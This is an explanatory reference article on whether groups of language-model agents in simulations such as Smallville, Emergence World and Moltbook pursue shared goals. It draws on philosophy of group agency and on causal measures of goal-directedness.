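# Do simulated societies of language-model agents pursue collective goals?

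## What is a simulated society of language-model agents?

A simulated society of language-model agents is a group of computer programs that interact with one another, or with a shared environment, over many steps, with a large language model choosing what each program does. A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The model only produces text, so each agent program repeatedly gives it a description of a situation, reads the action it chooses, and carries out that action.

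Social scientists simulated societies for decades before language models existed, but they had to write the agents' decision rules by hand. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) let a language model make the decisions instead. They put 25 characters into Smallville, a simulated town resembling the computer game The Sims, and watched them for two simulated days. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of the field, counts 576 studies that simulate societies with language models, in 350 papers from December 2022 to May 2026. Observers have reported groups of agents organising parties, extending constitutions and spreading religions, and some of the reports read as if the groups wanted to do these things.

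### One step of an agent

Park and colleagues published their prompts, the texts that the software gives the model, so a reader can follow a single step from start to finish. They describe John Lin, one of the 25 characters, in one paragraph as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, is married to Mei, and has a son, Eddy, who studies music theory. The software splits this paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. A text that gives an agent a character, role or biography is called a persona.

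At 4:56 on a simulated February afternoon John is home early from work and Eddy is out for a short walk. The game server keeps a record of where everyone is and sends each agent whatever lies within its visual range, so a sentence about Eddy's walk lands in John's memory. That memory by now holds far more than a prompt can. The software therefore scores every entry on three counts and keeps the highest scorers:

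score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5 per cent with each game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so a memory not retrieved for a week has a recency of about 0.43. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model gave the memory when it formed (cleaning a room got a 2, asking a crush out on a date an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The software rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds them with equal weight.

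For John, the search finds that Eddy is his son, that Eddy has a composition to write for class, and that Eddy likes to walk in the garden when thinking about music. The software puts these facts into a prompt with a summary of John's character, the time and the new observation, and asks the model whether and how John should react. The model's output is that John could ask Eddy about the composition. The software then revises John's plan from that minute on and prompts the model for his opening line. Eddy's program receives the line as a new observation and follows the same steps, and the two agents exchange remarks until one ends the conversation.

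Without a plan, Park and colleagues explain, the model would send a student named Klaus to lunch at noon, again at half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is a sensible choice each time. So each day the software has the model sketch the day in five to eight blocks, then split these into hours and finally into stretches of five to fifteen minutes. Two or three times a day, the software also has the model draw general conclusions from the latest hundred memories, and it stores those conclusions as memories too.

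Scaffolding is everything around the model that shapes behaviour, such as memory, planning routines, tools, rules, schedules and platform templates. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes memory, reflection, planning and communication modules as the typical set, whereas *The Energy Society* (2026), which studies cooperation under survival pressure, uses only a plain log of past actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a course text whose students run the Smallville design with two kinds of memory, warns that changing one word in a persona, or slightly changing how memories are weighted, can fundamentally alter how an agent acts.

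Scaffolding and persona can both carry a seeded goal, an aim that a designer or user wrote into a prompt, a rule or an agent's memory. Sometimes the goal is explicit. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), every agent receives a stated goal connected with a social event. In other cases the goal is one of many details in the prompt. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town of ten agents built at the company Emergence AI, and prints the prompt that the software reassembles for every turn. The prompt lists the weather, the landmarks, the agent's relationships and memories, and its energy level, which kills the agent if it reaches zero. It also lists civic duties, such as proposing new tools at the town hall and persuading others to support them. Each role has a "north star" as well. The Innovation Leader's is to have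 the city's highest rate of proposals, collaborations and experiments. The Conflict Mediator, despite the title, is told to create conflict and to force the issue when the others agree too easily. An observer who sees many proposals or a public quarrel in this town has to take these instructions into account.

### How agents become a society

Ten such programs running side by side are not yet a society. They become one when the output of each enters the input of the others. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, put this into two equations. Agent *i* has an internal state *h*ᵢ. An exchange function φ takes the states of all *n* agents and delivers to each one its share of social information *d*ᵢ, that is, what the others have said and done. The agent forms its next state from that information and from its own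 observation *e*ᵢ of the environment:

(*d*₁, …, *d*ₙ) = φ(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ)

new *h*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

Since the new states go back into φ at the next step, every agent is both a source and a receiver. This excludes some experiments that are called multi-agent simulations. If a researcher tells one agent that ten peers have chosen option A and asks for its choice, the peers exist only as text in the prompt, and the agent cannot affect them. *The PIMMUR Principles* classifies such designs as single-agent tasks.

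In practice φ is software that takes several forms. The simplest passes messages, so one agent's sentence becomes another's observation. A shared map lets agents affect what others observe without sending messages. In Smallville, for example, when an agent makes espresso, the server changes the coffee machine from idle to brewing, and any agent within range sees that it is in use.

A simulated market limits agents to a few kinds of action. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) give customer and business agents five: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. The trading rules can matter as much as the traders. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) keeps four buyers, four sellers and their payoffs fixed, changes only the trading rules, and gets different group results. When the agents bargain in pairs, prices come out near the competitive level,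 but many profitable trades never happen.

Finally, a feed is a stream of posts that each agent reads and adds to. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that resembles Reddit, agents visit on a timer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a person installs Moltbook's instruction file on an agent, and the agent's scheduler then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server every thirty minutes. The agent follows the checklist, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) gives the interval as about four hours. Anyone who edits the checklist changes the instructions for every agent that follows it.

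Some of the software that links the agents is itself a language model. In Concordia, a framework that *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) discusses, a "game master" describes the consequences of the agents' actions. Emergence World has an administrator that the residents cannot see. When a proposal wins 70 per cent of the residents' vote, the administrator amends the constitution or registers the new tool. The designers set this procedure for turning votes into law.

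### Towns, economies and platforms

The societies in the literature fall roughly into three kinds. In a simulated town, agents with homes and occupations move about a map and talk to whomever they meet, as the 25 characters of Smallville do. In a simulated economy, agents earn, trade or share something scarce. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026), for example, 100 agents worked, shopped and ran businesses on a map of Lakeside in Pokhara, Nepal, for up to 26 simulated weeks. On an agent-only social platform, agents post and reply while people may only watch. The largest by far is Moltbook, where *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia and two co-authors, 2026) reports over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

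The kinds overlap, since Emergence World is a town with a currency and a billboard. For tracing where a goal came from, it is more useful to divide the societies by who wrote the prompts. The builders of a town or an economy wrote all of them and can publish them. On Moltbook, each agent's human owner writes its configuration files, and *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that these stay on the owner's machine, where neither the platform nor anyone studying it can read them. An outsider who reads a striking post there therefore cannot see whether the owner asked for it.

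### What the builders wanted

People build these societies for different reasons, and the reason decides which prompts are fair.

Some simulated societies are meant to imitate human beings. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), a magazine feature, describes a London company, Artificial Societies, that models personas on real individuals to forecast how groups of people will react to news or advertising. Its co-founder James He compares the system to an orchestra with a conductor, rather than one whose players negotiate the rhythm among themselves. Central control is not a flaw in a system built for forecasting, provided the forecasts are accurate.

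Others study the AI itself. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) contrasts its auctions, which it runs to find out how language-model agents behave, with traditional agent-based models, which use agents as instruments for studying the economy. Emergence World was also built to study the agents, in particular how they drift over weeks without supervision.

A third aim is engineering, where the builder wants a particular behaviour and does not care whether it arises by itself. Park and colleagues partly had this aim in building Smallville. A game developer who wants a town to hold a Valentine's Day party would ordinarily have to script tens of characters, but they only had to give one character, Isabella Rodriguez, the intention to throw one. Seeding the intention saves labour, but it weakens the party as evidence that the town came up with the idea itself.

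*The PIMMUR Principles* offers a practical test for such cases, which is to imagine the simulation without the instruction. If the simulation could no longer run, the instruction was procedural and does no harm. If it would run as before but the reported behaviour would plausibly disappear, the instruction produced the behaviour. In a study of rumours, "Interact with neighbors" passes this test, and an order to show confirmation bias fails. The purpose of the study also matters. Making most agents selfish spoils a general study of whether groups contribute to a common pot, but it is appropriate if the researcher wants to know how selfish people fare.

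Whether a group of agents has a goal of its own is a question about the AI, so it doesn't matter whether the group resembles a human one. The answer depends heavily on who put the goal there. By that standard, the north stars of Emergence World would probably fail the deletion test, because without them the town would still run but would very likely see fewer proposals.

### Ten agents and a park

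Suppose ten agents live in a simulated town with a littered park, and by Saturday evening the park is clean. We cannot tell from the clean park alone how this happened, because at least four quite different sequences of events could have led to it.

Perhaps a depot in the town pays one credit for every empty bottle. The agents need credits, so they collect bottles, and the park gets clean as a by-product. No prompt, plan or message mentions a clean park. Real simulations also produce outcomes that no agent aimed at. In the Pokhara economy, for example, money largely stopped circulating, though no agent was trying to make that happen. Such an outcome can still be emergent. Ferrarotti and colleagues use the word for phenomena that neither the individual agents nor the environment can fully explain in isolation. That definition does not require any agent to want the outcome, so a report of emergent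 behaviour does not by itself show that there was a goal.

Alternatively, all ten personas might mention a love of tidy parks. Each agent picks litter, and would do so even if the other nine were switched off. They may clean the same lawn twice before anyone gets to the pond. These are ten individual aims that happen to have the same content. Language-model agents are especially prone to this because they often run on copies of one model, so they have similar tendencies before they communicate.

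A user could also have told all the agents to clean the park together at ten o'clock. One agent takes the paths, another the pond, and a third brings bags. This is coordination, and it may be impressive, since the agents' actions fit together better than if each acted independently, but the goal came from the user. The same is largely true if the user tells only one agent, which then recruits the other nine, roughly as happened with the party in Smallville. The agents do more of the work among themselves, but the goal still comes from one line of text.

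In the remaining history, nobody wrote anything about the park. The agents grumble about the bottles, one suggests a clean-up, others object to the date, and they settle on Saturday. Two don't show up, so the others take over their work at the pond. Wind scatters the rubbish overnight, and they come back on Sunday. Even an agent whose persona prefers the library shows up, because the group has decided. The group now has the goal of a clean park, and knowing this helps predict what its members will do next.

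The idea of a clean-up need not be original for this last history to count. Ferrarotti and colleagues stress that language models, unlike the agents in earlier multi-agent research that started with no knowledge, bring a large stock of social knowledge from their training, which surely includes volunteer clean-ups. But the group must adopt the aim through interaction among the agents. Actual records are also less clear-cut than the park example. An agent instructed to launch collaborations may propose something that nine others then freely reshape and make their own. Classifying such a case requires explicit criteria, which the next section sets out.

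Park and colleagues saw guests arrive at a party at the right time, Akkil and colleagues saw agents pass laws, and observers of Moltbook have seen thousands of communities form. Which of the four histories led to each of these results?

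## What would show that a group pursues a goal of its own?

Philosophers asked this question about courts, companies and political parties long before anyone simulated a society of language-model agents. According to one family of answers, a group pursues a goal if we can predict it better by treating it as having one, even if we find no mind inside it.

### Goals as a way of predicting

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use its physical make-up, as a cook does to predict what a hot burner will do to a pot. We can assume that it works as its designer intended, as we do when we predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening the case. Or we can take the intentional stance, in which we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, and predict that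 it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this third way really does have beliefs and desires.

In Dennett's example, Mrs Gardner confirms on the phone that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then asks for a bottle of wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracked every particle could predict the same thing, but only by calculating each turn and near-collision along the road. Dennett argues that this Martian would still be missing something real. The driver could take many routes and buy the wine in any of several shops, and the two people would still arrive with a bottle.

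Researchers who run simulated societies are nearly in the Martian's position, since they can log every prompt and output. From those logs they can explain step by step how ten agents came to clean a park. This explanation does not rule out that the group had a goal of cleaning the park, just as the Martian's calculation does not rule out that the driver wanted to get home.

One worry about the intentional stance is that it fits everything. Dennett illustrates this with the lectern in his lecture room. We could explain why it stays put by treating it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this gives us no predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the belief and desire to match. Assuming that a chess player wants to win does help us predict their next move,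 because it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to perhaps half a dozen.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a stricter test, in which a description of a system as goal-seeking must also hold in situations unlike those the observer based it on. An observer who reads a month of logs from a simulated town and concludes that the agents wanted a constitution may have described them as Dennett described the lectern, by attributing a goal that predicts nothing new. Correctly predicting something that was not in the logs would begin to support the conclusion.

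### A court that disagrees with its judges

Dennett applies his test to clams and thermostats as well as people, so nothing in it excludes groups. But the members of a group have goals too, and if ten agents each want a clean park, "the group wants a clean park" may just be shorthand for that. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates the conditions that he and Philip Pettit set for any agent, whether a person, a robot or a firm. An agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A group agent has to meet these conditions as a group. List does not count strikers, or villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, as group agents merely for acting together, because we can explain what they do by looking at the individuals, even where they share an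 intention. He does allow the members of a group agent to disagree deeply about what the group should do.

It may seem odd that a group could hold a view that differs from its members' views. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, shows how it happens with a puzzle from legal theory. A court of three judges must hold a defendant liable if, and only if, the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant had a duty of care. The judges form these opinions:

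| | Negligence caused the injury? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on each proposition, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Polling the members one proposition at a time therefore does not produce a view that the court could consistently hold.

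The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deriving the verdict from them, in which case it finds the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. It could also keep the majority's conclusion and reject a premise that a majority accepts. In an example from Pettit, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They should do it if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice although each condition has majority support. If the company decides by voting on the conditions, it will make a sacrifice that none of its members supports.

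List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. For connected propositions like the court's, no rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, counts all members equally, and settles each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone.

A group with a lasting purpose cannot easily ignore inconsistencies among its decisions. Pettit imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and votes in September on whether to spend more on everything else. Simple majorities could commit it to all three policies, even if every member votes with a balanced budget in mind. Such a party could not pursue any purpose well, so Pettit expects groups with a purpose to let their earlier decisions bind their later ones. Once they do, he argues,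 they form and revise judgments and intentions rationally as groups, which makes them agents in their own right.

A consistent record is not enough, however, because a member can produce one for private reasons. Judge A, who wants the defendant to go free, can foresee how a vote on the premises will end and pretend to doubt that negligence caused the injury. Only Judge C then accepts that premise, so the court finds no liability and its three findings are consistent. But Judge A's aim explains the verdict better than the court's reasoning does. Before we credit a group with a view or a goal, we have to compare an explanation based on the group's reasoning with one that mentions only the members.

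A group can also act together once without being an agent. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes people on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They share an aim and a plan, but nothing in the way the group is organised determines what it would have done if a life raft had been lying on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what such helpful individuals might come up with. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for making new plans when circumstances change. Pettit calls this capacity purposive flexibility. For the same reason, he counts a simple robot as an agent if it can set bottles upright whatever their size and position, but he does not count a sunflower, though it reliably turns to face the sun.

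### Replacing many agents with one

These accounts are verbal, and "predicts well" leaves open how well. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on it for single agents. In their example a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues construct a range of imaginary mice that seek cheese with every degree of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the one that best predicts the real mouse and compare its predictions with a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability that each assigns to what the mouse does:

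score = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal its actions cannot affect. Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that a system pursues it. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the best possible policy scored lower, because more careless policies would also have reached the target. For the same reason, if agents in a simulated town talk all day and end up knowing one another, this is weak evidence that they set out to build a community.

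Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend the predictive idea to groups. They begin with a detailed, low-level causal model of all the individual agents, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others. Some variables are events, such as an agent's action. Each event has a mechanism, which for an action is the agent's policy for choosing it. Policies can respond to other agents' policies and to what is at stake.

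The next step is a simpler, high-level model in which one agent replaces several. This agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility given everything else in the model.

Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns detailed events into group-level events, for example the movements of ten agents into "the park is clean by Saturday". The other, ω, turns interventions on the members into interventions on the group. An intervention is a change that someone imposes from outside, such as altering what the agents like or what an action leads to. The high-level model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers, the following two probability distributions are the same:

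low-level outcomes after *y*, translated by τ = high-level outcomes after ω(*y*)

In other words, we can change the members, let them settle into a new equilibrium and translate the result, or we can translate the change first and work out how the single imagined agent would respond. If both methods always give the same result, we lose nothing by treating the group as one agent. The equation also has to hold when nobody intervenes, but that alone would not be enough, because an observer can fit a story about a group's goal to one undisturbed run much more easily than to the group's reactions to a series of changes.

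A group's goal can differ from what a count of its members' goals would suggest. In an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning, the critic tries to predict rewards accurately and the actor chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Neither component maximises the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that in the simple one-step case the pair is equivalent to a single agent that does.

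In the other example, by contrast, two agents share a goal but may fail to act as one agent. Each chooses 0 or 1, and both care about the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both are at 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would never pick that outcome, so the one-agent model fails. The model becomes valid if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose 1. A shared goal does not make a group agent unless the members also reason or communicate in a way that coordinates their choices.

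If a utility function assigns the same number to every outcome, every action is as good as every other. Whatever a system does then counts as a rational choice, and any object, even a lectern, qualifies as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that this description never leads to a false prediction because it leads to no real prediction. They therefore reserve the term non-trivial agent for a system whose policy differs between at least two settings of its surroundings. This excludes the lectern, which does the same thing in every setting. It does not exclude the constant utility function itself, since a system that changed its policy at random would still meet the condition with a constant utility. So the proposed utility function also has to narrow down what the group will do.

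This condition yields a result that can rule out group agency. If no member's policy ever responds to changes elsewhere, then, under some technical assumptions about the translations, no non-trivial group-level agent exists. For example, ten agents that each sweep a path at nine o'clock whatever happens cannot form a non-trivial group agent. For language-model agents, the answer may depend on whether the analyst treats messages in an agent's prompt as inputs to a fixed policy or as the means by which the agent revises its policy. The underlying model is normally frozen, so the rule that turns the whole prompt into an action never changes, but the agent's behavior in the park can still change when a message mentions that the depot has closed.

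### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried out their criterion on a simulated population of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen benefits from the country's own pollution *q*, with diminishing returns, and suffers from the world total *Q*:

citizen's utility = *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. The high-level model replaces the citizens with five countries, each with a utility function of the same form but with its own *A*, *B* and *D*. The researchers intervene by lowering *a*, citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and then compute where the votes settle. They train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate the 1,000 individual changes into changed preferences for the five countries, and test the resulting forecasts on 500 new interventions.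 The baseline is a forecast that an intervention changes nothing.

They repeated this under three voting rules. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level that maximises the sum of their utilities. Under median voting, the country adopts the median vote. Under the random dictator rule, the preferences of one randomly chosen citizen decide the level in each country. The table gives the mean absolute error of the forecasts, the average distance between forecast and actual pollution, summed over the five countries.

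| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The VCG result was certain to be good, because adding up citizens' utilities of this form gives a national utility of the same form. The five-agent model is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect training. The median voting result is more interesting because no such argument guaranteed success, yet the countries still behaved very nearly like single agents. With random dictators, the model did worse than a forecast of no change. That fits the intuition that a country has no steady aim when a lottery decides whose aim counts, but it is weaker evidence than the other two results because any single forecast does badly when the outcome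 depends on a lottery. Jørgensen and colleagues also take the failure as a sign that the translation is hard to learn, which leaves open whether a better one exists.

The citizens and their preferences stayed the same, and only the rule for combining their votes changed. So how much a group resembles an agent can depend on its institutions as well as its members. In simulated societies, those institutions are often part of the scaffolding, such as the voting rule in Emergence World.

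The citizens in this experiment are equations, and Jørgensen and colleagues discuss groups of language-model agents only as a future application. The baseline is also easy to beat, since it ignores the interventions. The experiment does not compare forecasts based on the countries' aims with forecasts based on the citizens' separate aims. It could hardly have done so, because the citizen-level model generated the data and is correct by definition. For a group of language-model agents, nobody starts with a correct model of the members, so the comparison with their separate aims becomes the important one.

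### The four checks

The following questions are this reference's own synthesis of these accounts. None of the works above lists them together.

- Pattern: does the agents' behaviour differ from that of independent agents?
- Source: who supplied the aim?
- Group-level prediction: does one group aim predict behaviour in new conditions better than the members' separate aims?
- Correction: when something blocks the group, does it change its means and keep its end?

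To tell whether agents are coordinating, an observer needs to know what the same agents do without contact. Ten similar posts from copies of one model don't prove coordination, because the copies might have written them without any contact. Christoph Riedl's information-theoretic test, which a later section explains, is one way to make the comparison precise. A positive result establishes coordination but doesn't show that the group has a goal, since traders can arrive at a market price that none of them was trying to reach.

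The source of a goal determines whether it is emergent, but not whether the group pursues it. A goal is emergent if it arose from interaction among the agents and nobody specified it in advance. Goals may instead come from a persona, a user's request, a platform's checklist or a rule of the simulated world. They may also come from the model's training, if each agent would propose the same goal when asked alone. Pettit's examples of purposive groups include committees that an outside authority has set up to award a prize, and trusts that follow a founder's instructions. Agents can likewise pursue a goal that a designer wrote into their prompts, and may do so skilfully and as a group.

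To test whether a group-level aim helps predict what the agents do, an experimenter needs two forecasts made from the same information. One assigns a single aim to the group, and the other assigns each agent the aim that its persona, instructions and behaviour when alone suggest. The experimenter then changes something and sees which forecast was right. Replacing a member is a particularly good test, because Pettit expects a group agent to keep its attitudes when its members change. Rerunning every prompt would presumably beat both forecasts, but it isn't a rival to them because it uses far more information.

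Correction is a group's adjustment to one kind of new condition, an obstacle, which helps distinguish a goal from a habit. If the agents always meet in the café and the café closes, a group that wants to meet will go elsewhere. This counts as correction only if the agents make the change themselves, not if the software automatically moves every event from a closed café to the park.

The four ways in which ten agents might come to clean a park fare quite differently:

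| How the park got clean | Pattern | Source | Group-level prediction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A depot pays for bottles | Little: each agent would collect bottles alone | Nobody aimed at a clean park | Fails: if the depot closes, collecting stops | Fails: the agents look for other ways to earn |
| Every persona loves tidy parks | None: they clean the same lawn twice | Whoever wrote the personas | No better than ten separate aims | Each agent adjusts, but none covers for another |
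| A user orders a joint clean-up | Yes: they divide the work | The user | Unknown until conditions change | Unknown until something gets in the way |
| The agents decide on it themselves | Yes | The agents, in conversation | Passes: even the agent that prefers the library comes | Passes: others take over the pond, and they return after the wind |

The clean-up that a user orders is the hardest case to judge. The ten agents may really be working as a group towards a borrowed goal, or each may be carrying out an instruction, and a single undisturbed run will not show which. Records are often enough to settle pattern and source, provided that the prompts are available and somebody has run the agents separately. Testing prediction and correction usually takes an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues' measure for single agents has the same limit, because it requires the ability to try out different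 policies in the environment and cannot be computed from observational data alone.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit also requires two things of human groups that the checks leave out. Members must knowingly go along with what the group asks of them, and the group must have an authorised voice through which it can make commitments. Ant colonies have neither, which is why he contrasts them with human groups. Applying the first requirement to language-model agents would mean deciding whether a single agent knowingly does anything, and the checks are meant to work without an answer to that.

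### Is the standard too cheap?

Dennett's reply deals with lecterns, but a subtler form of the objection remains. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute the definition that MacDermott and colleagues use, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that their score depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the observer allows enough utility functions and lets them refer to the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the top score, because some function rewards exactly what it did. They remark that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would therefore tell us little.

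Groups give the observer even more freedom. Someone studying a platform as large as Moltbook can choose which agents make up the group, which weeks to look at and which outcome to call the goal. With that much choice, they can find some set of accounts that seems to have been working towards almost any outcome. A manifesto makes this worse because the observer can take the goal from the agents' own words, though the group may have produced nothing else.

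Dennett answers that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. An observer may choose any candidate aim, but the forecast based on it either comes true or does not. He accepts that two interpretations may sometimes predict equally well, and that there may then be no further fact about which is correct. His view seems right, but it limits the problem only if the observer commits to the candidate aim before seeing the result. For the checks, this means naming the group, the aim and the expected reaction in advance. The aim should also concern something other than the agents' own output, such as the state of the park, the stock of a shared resource or the actions of agents outside the group. MacDermott and colleagues similarly avoid trivial scores by choosing variables that exclude the system's actions.

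These checks still depend on the observer, because a group can fail them for every goal that anyone thought to test and still be pursuing another. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, where a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal and doesn't prove that the system has none.

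## Did the agents in Smallville and Project Sid form shared projects?

Two of the best-known things that groups of language-model agents have done together are a Valentine's Day party and a vote on taxes. Agents held the party in Smallville in 2023. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a technical report from the company Altera, describes the vote, which took place in the video game Minecraft.

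Smallville and Project Sid are both dated now. For Smallville, Park and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, and spent thousands of dollars to simulate two days. For Project Sid, the Altera researchers relied mainly on GPT-4o, and their runs lasted between 20 minutes and about four hours. Newer platforms, such as Emergence World, run for longer and mix models from several companies. Akkil and colleagues used it to run five towns for 15 days. The older studies are still useful because their designers reported what they had told the agents, so readers can trace each outcome to the text that prompted it.

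### One intention and five guests

Park and colleagues gave Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there on 14 February from five to seven. They also gave Maria Lopez, a regular at the café, a secret crush on a fellow student, Klaus Mueller. They wrote nothing else about the party. However, *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which rebuilds the town to run at lower cost, describes Isabella as planning to invite as many people as possible. If that aim was also in her initial memory, the idea of inviting people came from the designers, as did the party.

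Several steps then had to succeed before a guest attended the party. When Isabella met a customer, the software had to retrieve the party from her memory, and the model had to make her mention it. The invitation became one of the guest's many memories, and on the morning of the 14th it had to be prominent enough for the model to include the party in the guest's plan for the day. At five o'clock the software had to pick the café from all the places the guest knew.

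Some of the Smallville agents joined in Isabella's Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. Maria came in and agreed to help, and that night she asked Klaus to go to the party with her. Five guests, including Maria and Klaus, arrived at 5 pm the next day.

After the two days, Park and colleagues asked all 25 agents whether they knew about the party. They counted a "yes" only if they could find the conversation in which the agent had heard the news. Thirteen agents (52 per cent) knew. These were Isabella and twelve agents who had been invited, seven of whom stayed away. Three of the seven cited other commitments, such as the painter Rajiv Patel, who was busy with a forthcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go. Agents' memories could also be inconsistent. In one interview,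 Tom Moreno remembered that he meant to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure that there was a party.

Other agents also tried to change the party, suggesting a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking session. Isabella rarely refused, although the ideas did not suit her character, and her own interests gradually moved towards theirs until she described herself as very interested in literature. A party that many agents redesign could become a shared project, whoever first thought of it. However, Park and colleagues do not report that the Shakespeare reading took place, and they suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made their agents too cooperative.

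The town also became much better acquainted. Park and colleagues counted a pair of agents as connected if each knew of the other, and measured the share of possible pairs that were connected:

density = 2*E* / (*V*(*V* − 1))

Here *E* is the number of connected pairs and *V* the number of agents. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so as density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, the number of connected pairs rose from about 50 to about 222. This could happen without any agent intending it. By the end, the average agent knew and was known by almost 18 of the other 24, but nearly half the town had not heard of the party.

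### What the memory tests measured

Park and colleagues also tested which parts of an agent's memory mattered. At the end of the two days, they interviewed agents using versions of the software with some kinds of memory switched off. For comparison, they asked human crowdworkers to answer in the agents' place. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked the answers by how believable they were. The ratings below come from TrueSkill, a system for ranking players in multiplayer games. A higher rating means that evaluators preferred that version more often.

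| Who answered | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Agent with its full memory | 29.89 |
| Agent without reflections | 26.88 |
| Agent without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Agent without observations, plans or reflections | 21.21 |

The software stores general conclusions, called reflections, as memories. Without them, Maria could not think of a birthday present for her friend Wolfgang, despite their many conversations. With reflections, she suggested books on composing music with mathematics.

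These results come from interviews, so they don't show which parts of the agents the party depended on. Every reduced version drew on memories that the full version had collected. Park and colleagues chose not to rerun the town for each version because the runs would have diverged, making them hard to compare. We therefore don't know whether an agent without plans would have come to the party.

### A candidate without a campaign

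Sam Moore's run for mayor began in the same way, with an intention that the designers placed in his memory. Sam told Tom about it in the grocery store. Later Tom discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, who had heard the news from somebody else. After two days, eight agents, or 32 per cent of the town, knew that Sam was running.

Some agents formed opinions of Sam, and one exchange suggests a joint decision. John told a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and their neighbour Yuriko had all agreed to vote for Sam. Park and colleagues also print a conversation in which Tom told Isabella that he disliked Sam and thought him out of touch. The two exchanges may come from different runs, but they are a reason not to accept an agent's report of an agreement without finding the agreement itself. Park and colleagues report no vote and no campaign team, so this is only a case of news spreading.

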